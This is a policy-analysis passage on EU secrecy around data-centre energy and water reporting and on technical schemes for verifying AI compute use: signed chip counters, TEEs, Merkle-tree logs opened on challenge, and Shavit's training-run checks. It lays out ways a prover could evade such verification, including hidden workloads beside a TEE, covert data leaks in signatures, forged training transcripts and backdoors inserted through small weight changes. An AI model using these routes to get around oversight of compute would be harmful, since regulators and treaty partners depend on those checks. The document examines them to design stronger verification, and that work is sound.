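The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. By 15 May each year, operators must enter information about each site for the previous calendar year in a European database. This includes the site's owner and location, installed power, total energy use, water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic in and out. The Commission can see all of this information, and each national government can see it for sites on its own territory, but the public sees only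 national and EU-wide figures. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and governments to keep all information about individual sites confidential, and classifies it in advance as commercially sensitive for freedom-of-information requests.

For each country, the public database gives the number of sites in each size category, their total installed power, energy use and water use, and several average efficiency ratios. One of these is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Averages for a type or size of data centre appear at national level only if the category contains at least three sites.

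This three-site minimum is a much cruder safeguard than the p% rule. It counts sites, not owners, so all three could belong to one company. Each average is weighted by energy use, so if one site uses 90% of the energy in its category, the average will be close to that site's own ratio. The national totals have no minimum. If a small country has one site in the top category (over 10 MW), four in the 500–1,000 kW category, and a total installed power of 62 MW, the four small sites account for between 2 and 4 MW, so the large one must have between 58 and 60 MW. But in a country with many large sites, the open-ended top category hides a great deal, because an 11 MW building and a campus fifty times its size are in the same category.

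#### The reasons for secrecy

In the regulation, the European Commission justifies confidentiality by citing the underlying Energy Efficiency Directive, which bars publication of information that trade secret laws protect and provides for a database that is public "on an aggregated level". *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) cites sources close to the matter who give a more practical motive, the Commission's fear that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site.

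DIGITALEUROPE (2024), an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted measures to prevent the disclosure of confidential business information, and recommended that the authorities erase all reported data within two years. In a consultation response reproduced in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, Microsoft argued that energy and traffic figures would let competitors see where demand was strongest and therefore where to invest. It also warned that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth would know how much traffic would overwhelm it, and that traffic data finer than monthly would help attackers measure their success.

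The point about bandwidth is persuasive, but the point about monthly data has little bearing on the final scheme, which collects annual figures. Neither point justifies withholding a site's annual water use. The argument about competitors is also weaker for water use, since Microsoft named only energy and traffic as examples. Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers, notes that Microsoft's submission addresses only some of the information, and that the Commission has not relied on the legal exception for public security.

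Schmidt and Joyner trace how the confidentiality clause came about. A draft from December 2023 said that the data would appear in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE each proposed the same additional article, which made all information about individual sites confidential, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word that March. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an official said anonymously that it had followed its usual practice of analysing the comments it received and adopting a text that reflected them. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and rejected other changes that the two organisations wanted.

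Secrecy has not produced complete reporting. According to Schmidt and Joyner, only 36% of eligible data centres, or about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Even fewer might have reported without the clause, but there is no way to tell. The gaps also make the published totals hard to interpret. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Commission's figures for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water, and mentions rises of 26% and 52%. A total that covers a minority of sites can rise because data centres are using more or because more of them are reporting. The published number of sites helps only a little, because one site can use a hundred times as much as another.

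#### The case for disclosure

The journalists' legal argument is based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty giving the public a right to environmental information. Authorities may withhold commercial information under the convention, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers cites a 2010 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must do this weighing in each case. It also cites a finding against Slovakia by the convention's compliance committee, after Slovakia's nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information secret. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the EU clause could violate transparency rules. One of them, Kristina Irion, accepted that some commercial information deserves protection but said that authorities should decide this case by case. *MEPs demand Commission scrap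 ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete the clause.

Meanwhile, reporters at the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed freedom-of-information requests in all 27 EU countries for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample of the whole dataset (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026). They describe the result as a "wall of silence". In an email from early 2025 that Schmidt and Joyner obtained, a senior Commission official had already told national authorities that they were obliged to keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

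On 21 September 2026 the Commission presented a rating scheme that reveals some information about each site. The scheme aims to make energy and water use more transparent and data centres in the same region easier to compare, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have two months to scrutinise the rules before they take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) says the July draft would give each site public grades from A to G for PUE and for water use per unit of computing energy, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027.

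A grade based on a ratio reveals little about the amount consumed. In the July draft, a site gets an A for water if it uses at most 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, and a G if it uses more than 1.00. A data centre whose equipment draws 100 MW all year could use 88 million litres and still get an A, while one that draws 1 MW would get a G for using 9 million. People near the larger site who want to know how it affects the local water supply would learn more from the total. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) makes this objection to the labels. In the complaint itself, Lighthouse Reports wrote that the choice of ratios has "no basis in technical constraints". The committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint was admissible.

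Industry dislikes the ratings for different reasons. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain, and that operators may have to use more energy to improve their water grade. These objections are to the method of comparison, not to disclosure itself. But they show a drawback of reducing a record to a grade, because a reader who sees only the grade can't correct for the climate.

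Outsiders have made their own estimates even though official figures are withheld. In December 2026, *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) presented energy, water and emissions estimates from an investigation of about 2,900 existing and planned data centres in 32 countries. Schmidt, Joyner and their partners used commercial data, operators' statements, planning documents and satellite images. Competitors could presumably do the same. The clause therefore protects operators less than it seems to, while the public must rely on estimates of figures that the authorities already hold.

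For compute reporting, the useful part of this dispute is the disagreement over who decides what counts as sensitive, and at what level of detail. The EU applied one rule to bandwidth, refrigerants and water alike. Gauci's harm test, applied field by field, would probably have kept bandwidth secret and released water use. The comparison has limits, because the Aarhus Convention gives the public a claim to environmental data that it may not have to training compute. (The EU AI Act has separate confidentiality rules for what developers tell regulators.)

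### Are totals enough to verify a rule?

Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks totals are too coarse for most of the rules that matter. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya starts from examples of rules the United States and China might agree on. Developers might have to keep their models' written reasoning readable by humans, commit to a record of every model during and after training, deploy only approved models, and prevent specified uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. A model's total training FLOP, or the share of a company's compute that goes to training, reveals very little about whether anyone followed these rules. For example, an approved model uses the same amount of compute to write a legitimate email as a fraudulent one. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every individual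 pass through a model, but asks readers whether this is "trying too much".

The argument is convincing for these four examples, but largely because they all concern what a model is or does. Other rules concern quantities, such as a duty to notify a regulator when a training run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, a cap on the size of a run, or a limit on the share of its compute that a company uses for training. A correct total for the right unit is enough to check compliance with these rules, and anything finer is unnecessary disclosure. The one-sided check on small companies needs even less information.

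Cankaya also says that totals are insufficient against covert development, and this objection applies to rules about quantities too. A company hiding a training run would report a false total, and the verifier would have almost nothing to check that single number against. Detailed records are harder to fake because they have to agree with one another and with physical evidence such as power use, but the verifier doesn't need to see them itself. Chips could sign the totals, or a secure environment could examine the records and release only a verdict, as in Cankaya's system.

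The assurance needed depends on who is checking. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to deceive a rival state. A domestic regulator that can fine companies, question staff and inspect premises can put more trust in a reported total, particularly if employees are free to tell the regulator when a total is false.

Even for narrow rules, larger companies need to report their totals more precisely. Suppose a company with a million H100s reports the share of its compute that goes to training, rounded to the nearest percentage point. One percent of its chips, running for three months at the speed in the earlier example, would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, and nearly four times the EU threshold. Rounding could therefore hide a frontier training run in this company's report,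 though the same rounding would be harmless in a small company's report.

Negotiators may also be drawn to rules about quantities simply because such rules are easier to check. Cankaya expects that verifiability will largely determine which rules are considered. Limiting rules to quantities could be a reasonable compromise if compute remained a good proxy for dangerous abilities, but Erben and colleagues already concede that the link has weakened. A treaty limited to totals would reveal few secrets and might be verifiable, but it could still miss much of what its negotiators were worried about.

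## Summaries computed and signed on the chip

The chips could supply some of the evidence that a bare total lacks. Each chip would count its own operations, reduce the count to a few agreed figures, sign them with a key that the chip's owner can't copy, and delete or lock away the detailed readings. The verifier would see no more detail than in an ordinary aggregate report, but would know the figures came from the hardware.

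### From counters to a total

AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the NVIDIA H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data passing between chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines a single counter, for the activity of the chip's matrix-multiplication units, with the clock speed to estimate what share of its peak speed a chip achieves, without any change to the training software. Multiplying that share by the peak speed and the running time gives the approximate FLOP. The verifier also needs to know the number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

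Users can control and reset today's counters. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for secure meters that the owner can't alter. These would feed a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Permanent memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing, so the chip might save its count only once an hour. An owner could then cut the power just before each save and erase most of an hour's work from the record. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the latest count when the power fails.

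The summary also has to cover a known period, but an owner might try to slow the chip's clock. The verifier can avoid relying on that clock by sending the chip a new random number at the start and end of each quarter. If the chip includes the number in its signed reading, it must have signed the reading after the verifier sent the number and before the verifier received the reply.

The chip then signs the reading with its private key, as in attestation, and a registry holds the matching public key. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, explains why this is more demanding than secure boot, the feature that stops a chip from loading unapproved firmware. Secure boot requires only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas a chip that signs reports has to keep its private key secret, because anyone who extracts the key can forge reports.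 Even a perfectly protected key doesn't make a report true, because the signing module signs whatever figure the meter gives it.

A company's total is then fairly easy to produce. A program checks every chip's signature and adds up the figures, and if it runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), it can release the sum without the individual readings. Calculating the compute used for a single model is harder, because chips pass results to one another. Suppose chip A does 5 units of work and sends its results to B and C, which both send theirs to D. If each chip passed on only a running total, D would count A's work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips instead exchange logs that list each source of work separately, so that D can count A's 5 units only once. A log of a million sources would take up about 30 MB. At that rate, a log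 listing the 16,384 chips in Meta's training run would take up about half a megabyte. The log would also show which chips worked together, so it should stay inside the protected hardware.

A monotonic counter makes it easy to check for missing periods. The difference between a reading on 1 January and one on 1 April includes all the work in between, even if some weekly reports never arrived.

Missing chips are a bigger problem, because the verifier needs a list of every chip that should report. Ansari considers a registry that tracks chips from factory to destruction feasible in the near term, since fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips as of 2023. Negotiators would have to decide which chips to include. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to enforce AI agreements, leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of its analysis. If a listed chip stops reporting,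 it may be broken, stolen or in secret use, and someone would have to check in person. Signed reports also can't reveal a data centre that nobody has found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about all methods that monitor how known chips are used.

### Three reports on the same training run

Suppose a developer repeats the Llama 3.1 training run described earlier, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% of peak the run takes about 68 days. Assume the chips are idle for the rest of the quarter.

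If the chips sign only their running time, the verifier receives a total of 26.7 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time at peak speed, which is below 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum would double, so the developer could have exceeded the threshold. The report also can't prove that the developer passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because running time doesn't show how efficiently the chips ran. It does make this very likely, since the chips would have to average less than 11% of their peak speed to stay below it.

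If the chips sign their measured operations, the verifier no longer has to guess the utilisation. The report conceals the number of chips and their efficiency, but a reader could still estimate the model's size from the total, as described earlier. The report also doesn't show whether the operations belonged to one run or fifty.

There is also some doubt about which operations to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so the counters could show 5.1 × 10²⁵ for a model whose training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ by the standard formula. Baker and colleagues discuss duplicated operations as a practical difficulty in compute accounting. A rule would have to specify which figure applies, especially for runs near the threshold.

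A signed yes-or-no answer to whether compute use is below a threshold discloses the least. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the answer would be yes, and the verifier couldn't tell whether the developer had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a thousandth of that. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, the answer would be no from the eighteenth day of training onward.

Individual chips can't give this answer. Each one performs only about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so all 16,384 could truthfully sign a statement that they were below 10²⁵. The chips' counts have to be added before the total is compared with the limit, and the result depends heavily on how many of the chips are counted. If the developer left out three-quarters of its chips, the answer for the 10²⁵ limit would change to yes. A verifier who received the total might notice that it was implausibly low for a company of that size, but couldn't notice this from a yes alone.

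### What current chips can do

O'Gara and colleagues divide the claims that a chip might certify into three kinds. Compute accounting measures how much work the chip did. Workload classification identifies the type of work, such as AI or non-AI, or the stage of a model's development. Detailed workload verification concerns the model or its data, such as whether the training set included material on building weapons.

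Ansari rates how close 20 governance mechanisms are to use, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The ratings come from a review of published work, not new tests. The table combines these ratings with what the two papers report about existing hardware.

| Kind of check | What current chips offer | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
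| Compute accounting | Performance counters and signing keys | Meters that the owner can't reset or bypass | Requires R&D |
| Workload classification | Counter and power readings that a classifier can use | Reliability against disguised workloads | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Detailed verification | TEEs on individual GPUs | Protection across the thousands of chips in a training run | Requires R&D |

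Workload classification is rated closer to use than compute accounting because Ansari's rating for classification covers cloud providers who analyse their own records in good faith. A classification signed by the chip would need the same protected meters as compute accounting.

The cheapest way to build those meters is to adapt the existing counters, possibly with new firmware alone, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware. A more secure design adds a separate processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. This gives engineers a single boundary to defend, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

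A third design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good defences against side-channel attacks and deliberate power glitches.

Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties. This seems sensible, but the enclosed processors will take a long time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Companies would meanwhile keep buying chips without secure meters, which is why O'Gara and colleagues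 favour methods that work on existing hardware.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, described earlier, doesn't fill the gap because it is a tool for operators, and the operator is the party that a verification scheme has to check.

US legislators are more interested in where chips are than in what they compute. The Chip Security Act, a response to smuggling into China, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them. An amendment by Huizenga (2026) to the House defence bill would have the government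 study ways to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other export-control bills had by then won the approvals needed to join the annual defence bill, the main one being a ban on selling NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China. A chip-location law such as the Chip Security Act would not produce compute reports, but it could create some of the infrastructure they need, such as a registry of chips and their public keys.

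### What each side has to believe

A signed summary is useful only if the verifier trusts that it is accurate and the prover trusts that the device sends nothing else. A single chip maker may struggle to meet both conditions. If American companies used NVIDIA's signatures to prove their compliance to China, Chinese officials would have to trust that NVIDIA, an American company, had not helped the US government forge them. If Chinese companies used the same chips to prove their compliance to the United States, they would have to trust that the chips weren't sending their secrets to American intelligence.

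The verifier also has to trust the chip maker, which certifies each chip's key. Anyone who controls the maker's certifying keys can produce valid reports from a chip that doesn't exist. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls this reliance on hardware vendors the biggest open question about using TEEs in treaties.

The prover worries that the reports could leak secrets. Many signatures contain a number that looks random, and a rogue chip could replace it with data. In a common type of signature, the chip could hide up to 32 bytes this way, readable only by a recipient who knew its private key. If 16,384 chips each signed one report a day, they could leak about half a megabyte daily. At that rate, stealing the weights of Meta's largest model would take thousands of years, but a single day would be enough to steal its architecture or a set of passwords.

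The prover can remove most of the risk that a chip leaks data through its reports, without having to trust the chip. It can route every report through its own network, hold back any message with an unexpected length or time, and require a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. The chip could still hide data in the last digits of a long number, but rounding the reported figures would leave very little room for this.

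Public suspicion could still defeat a technically sound design. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. It was never widely adopted because of worries about privacy and security flaws. Unlike the Clipper chip, a compute meter doesn't need access to anyone's messages, but the owner would have to be able to confirm this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the mechanism while keeping the rest of the chip secret.

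### Are TEEs good enough for monitoring?

Gloria Z argues that TEEs could let an auditor check how software handles data without seeing the data. For example, a company might have to run all its inference through a program that logs the compute used, and the hardware would attest that the program was running. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to keep customers' AI requests private, so companies have a commercial reason to fix flaws in TEEs. Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust in hardware, but Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

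One argument against using TEEs for verification is that commercial TEEs mainly protect against hostile software, such as another customer's program or a dishonest administrator's. In a verification scheme, the suspect owns the building and can open the machines. Gloria Z considers it relatively easy for a state to extract keys by tapping the connections between a processor and its memory. Researchers have also broken TEEs without touching the hardware, as in the Plundervolt attack, which used a processor's voltage controls to cause errors that leaked its keys.

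Even an unbroken TEE may not cover everything running on the machine, because attestation applies to one protected program. The operator could run a second one beside it for undeclared training. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could use 1% of its capacity this way to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This assumes that each GPU sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the speed in the Llama example, it would take nearly ten months, which is still well within the life of a chip.

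A meter built into the chip would largely solve this problem, since it would count every operation, whichever program requested it. The objection therefore applies much less to hardware counters than to logs that software keeps inside a TEE. But counters can also leak secrets. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used performance counters to extract secrets from programs inside a TEE. If a verifier or another customer could read the counters in detail, the monitoring system would weaken the confidentiality it was supposed to protect. Only the signing component should have access to the raw readings, and it should release them only as totals over long periods.

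O'Gara and colleagues suggest that monitoring may not need a full TEE. A secure meter connected to a small module that can only sign and encrypt might be enough, and would give attackers fewer weaknesses to look for. This looks like the better choice for compute accounting, because counting is simple and a TEE's ability to run any program mostly adds risk. Classification and detailed verification are harder to do without a TEE because they require more complicated programs.

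How secure the hardware has to be depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-funded criminals and other non-state groups, and states. Companies are likely to attack through software, and existing protections can counter many of these attacks. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but to hide a large training run it would have to repeat the work on thousands of chips. Ansari therefore thinks chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find traces of tampering. This reasoning fails if an attacker can alter every chip at once.

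### Hidden changes in the chip

An attacker could do that by changing the design or interfering with the factory. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), the US standards agency NIST places the risk of hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. A Trojan could leak the signing key or make the meter skip some operations after a secret signal.

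*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences and concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. According to the summary in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the attacks it considers include malicious circuits in components bought from other companies, changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors, and the replacement of one piece of silicon with another inside the finished package. No software update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

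*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists defences that have clear limits on their own. A designer can lock the design with a key that the factory doesn't have, but this doesn't help if the designer is the attacker. Tracking a chip through the supply chain shows where it has been, but not what it contains.

Inspectors can also examine finished chips under a microscope and compare them with the design. This often destroys the chip, so they would have to rely on samples. If 1% of the chips had a visible alteration, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But imaging can miss changes to the transistors' chemistry, and the comparison won't reveal a Trojan that is part of the official design.

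Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and using neutral third parties to inspect manufacturers that won't open their factories to everyone. Limiting the strictest checks in this way suits compute reporting well, because a small signing module is much easier to examine than an entire AI processor. Open designs for such modules already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. The two sides would still have to verify that the factory built the module correctly and connected its meter to every part of the chip that does arithmetic.

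Some researchers would rather not rely on the chip to report accurately. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measuring how quickly a GPU completes set tasks and how it uses its memory, which can indicate whether it is busy even if its firmware is untrustworthy. These signals are statistical and can't replace an exact count, but they might expose a chip that reported itself idle while working. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a more modest goal than perfect hardware, which is a verification system that either is very likely to catch evasion or keeps it too small to matter.

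Independent checks of this kind work better when there is a detailed record to compare with the summary. A chip that deletes its readings after signing protects the prover's secrets, but leaves nothing to examine if the verifier later suspects that the meter was faulty. Encrypting and keeping the readings would make a later examination possible, but someone might eventually steal them.

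## Sealed logs that are opened only on challenge

A developer can keep its detailed log private and still make it useful as evidence. It commits to the log while the chips are working, stores the contents on its own machines, and later opens a few records whose selection it could not predict. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) calls this "commit first, prove later" and favors it because committing to a computation takes much less work than proving every step. It also helps with confidentiality, because an examiner might see only a few hundred records out of millions.

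### The protocol step by step

1. While the chips work, the prover writes a record of each piece of work and attaches a long random number, called a salt.
2. At short, regular intervals, it hashes the new records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. It keeps the records and the salts.
4. Once the root is public, a random draw picks some of the records. The prover opens them, and the verifier checks that they match the root and that they are true.

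Suppose one day's log for a small cluster has four records: idle time, customers' requests, a training job and a test. If H is the hash function, the prover calculates

h₁ = H(record 1, salt 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and publishes only the root. If the draw picks record 3, the training job, the prover sends that record, its salt, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the record with its salt to get h₃, combines this with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the published root. If the prover has since rewritten the training job as a batch of customers' requests, h₃ comes out different, and so does everything above it. The verifier sees one record and two hashes, from which it can't work out the other three records.

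The prover has to publish the root promptly because it can rewrite the log until then. A company that published one root a month would have up to a month to fabricate a consistent log. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which uses a Merkle tree to protect a training dataset, suggests putting the root in a public log that accepts additions but no changes, so that nobody can backdate it.

The random draw of records to open must also come after the prover commits to the root. If the prover knew which records the verifier would open, it could record those truthfully and falsify the rest. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, the draw depends on a random value that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. This also stops the verifier from choosing the records that would be most valuable to a competitor. The order of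 events also matters when certifying that a secret model has some property. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several schemes for doing this and found that most either didn't specify when the prover first sees the test data or trusted the prover's model or training data.

### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. A random challenge hits a true record with probability 1 − f, so k independent challenges all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

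P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of records that is false | Chance that 300 challenges catch one | Challenges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the size of the log. Three hundred work as well on a billion records as on a hundred thousand, so sampling suits very large clusters. But when the share of false records halves, the number of challenges needed roughly doubles, so sampling is poor at finding rare false records.

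How much this matters depends on the rule's compute threshold. If each record from the company with a million H100s in the earlier example covers the same number of chip-hours, one false record in 10,000 would hide about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP over three months, far below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Hiding 10²⁵ FLOP would require falsifying about 0.26% of the records, and roughly 1,170 challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about ten times as many challenges for the same chance.

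If records cover unequal amounts of work, a cheater could put an entire forbidden run into one record among a million. To prevent this, the prover could split large jobs into standard pieces, or the draw could weight records by their chip-hours, with signed totals from the chips to confirm that the prover hasn't understated them.

The formula also assumes that an examiner always recognises false records. If the examiner recognises only half of them, the verifier needs about twice as many challenges.

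### Shavit's design for training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied commitments and random checks to AI training in a design that later researchers have built on. The design has one part on the chip, one in the data centre and one in the supply chain.

Firmware on the chip pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the prover's own storage. The firmware hashes the copy and either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A snapshot of the weights is useful evidence because a particular program, random seed and sequence of training data almost inevitably produce those weights. A prover who wants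 to lie about the training has to find another history that leads to the same weights.

In the data centre, the prover keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the training settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. At first the prover gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. The prover later supplies the transcript itself to an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, repeats a few short segments of the training, and checks that the results are close to the checkpoints and the chip's snapshot. It reports only a pass or a fail. If the transcript passes, the verifier can use the same cluster to run programs that check compliance with the rule itself, for example by searching the training data for material on hacking.

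The supply-chain part is a registry of every advanced chip, like the one Ansari considers feasible. Inspectors pick chips from the registry at random, check their serial numbers, read their hashes and look for tampering.

Shavit's calculation of how many chips to inspect follows the sampling formula. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run of that size would occupy at least 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of containing evidence, and the company would need about 770 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) would require 24,300, while one of 1.3 × 10²⁶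 would require only 60. (Strictly, inspectors can count on catching only runs of twice these sizes, because a snapshot from before the run passes the limit doesn't incriminate anyone.)

The prover would gain little by spreading the work differently. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection, while using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5%, because inspectors get more opportunities to sample each chip. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

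The main weakness is that Shavit could not offer a proven way to tell a real transcript from a forgery, and earlier methods for checking training histories had already turned out to be vulnerable to fakes. One partial defence is to make the prover commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't know what the snapshots will contain. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the training data doesn't exist in advance. The gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their best models. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, so that the prover has to commit to a forgery without knowing all the tests the verifier will run.

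The guarantee also does not cover chips exempt from taking snapshots. Shavit would exempt some chips because he knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

### Proving which data trained a model

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if a prover can construct a second training history that ends at the same weights, a model can appear to have been both trained and not trained on the same document. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to make such forgeries difficult.

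The first tool links the dataset to the training run. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a random number it chooses. The final hash is the seed for both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the dataset produces an unrelated order, so a prover who later swaps out a forbidden document cannot make the checkpoints match the altered dataset.

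The second tool tests whether the data was used in that order. A language model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. If the prover claims to have used a batch of text between two checkpoints, the model should improve more on that batch between those checkpoints than on text it has never seen. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original run. The verifier also repeats any segment that looks suspicious, along with a few random ones, which takes additional compute.

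Choi and colleagues tested these tools mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They could detect when someone had joined two separate runs or invented the checkpoints in between. Secretly added data was harder to find, because a verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. But the added data made the weights move unusually far in the segment where it was used, and repeating that segment exposed the addition, even when it was only 5% extra data from a collection of computer code.

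Choi and colleagues describe their tools as heuristics and list several attacks that would still work. A prover could add a modest amount of data in only a few segments, insert a backdoor with a small change to the weights, or perhaps hide a large change by misreporting how fast the model was learning. The defence based on data order doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Encouragingly, the memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, but the largest model they tested had only a billion parameters. The effect also weakened towards the end of training.

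*SciCheck*, a later paper on similar problems, concludes that statistics alone can't establish that anyone carried out a run, so its method also repeats random segments. Memorisation tests are therefore best used to choose which segments to repeat. In the form Choi and colleagues tested, memorisation tests also require the verifier to see the training data, weights and code. They suggest that the prover could give the verifier only hashes and supply the rest on a secure cluster, as in Shavit's design.

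### Commitments inside the training process

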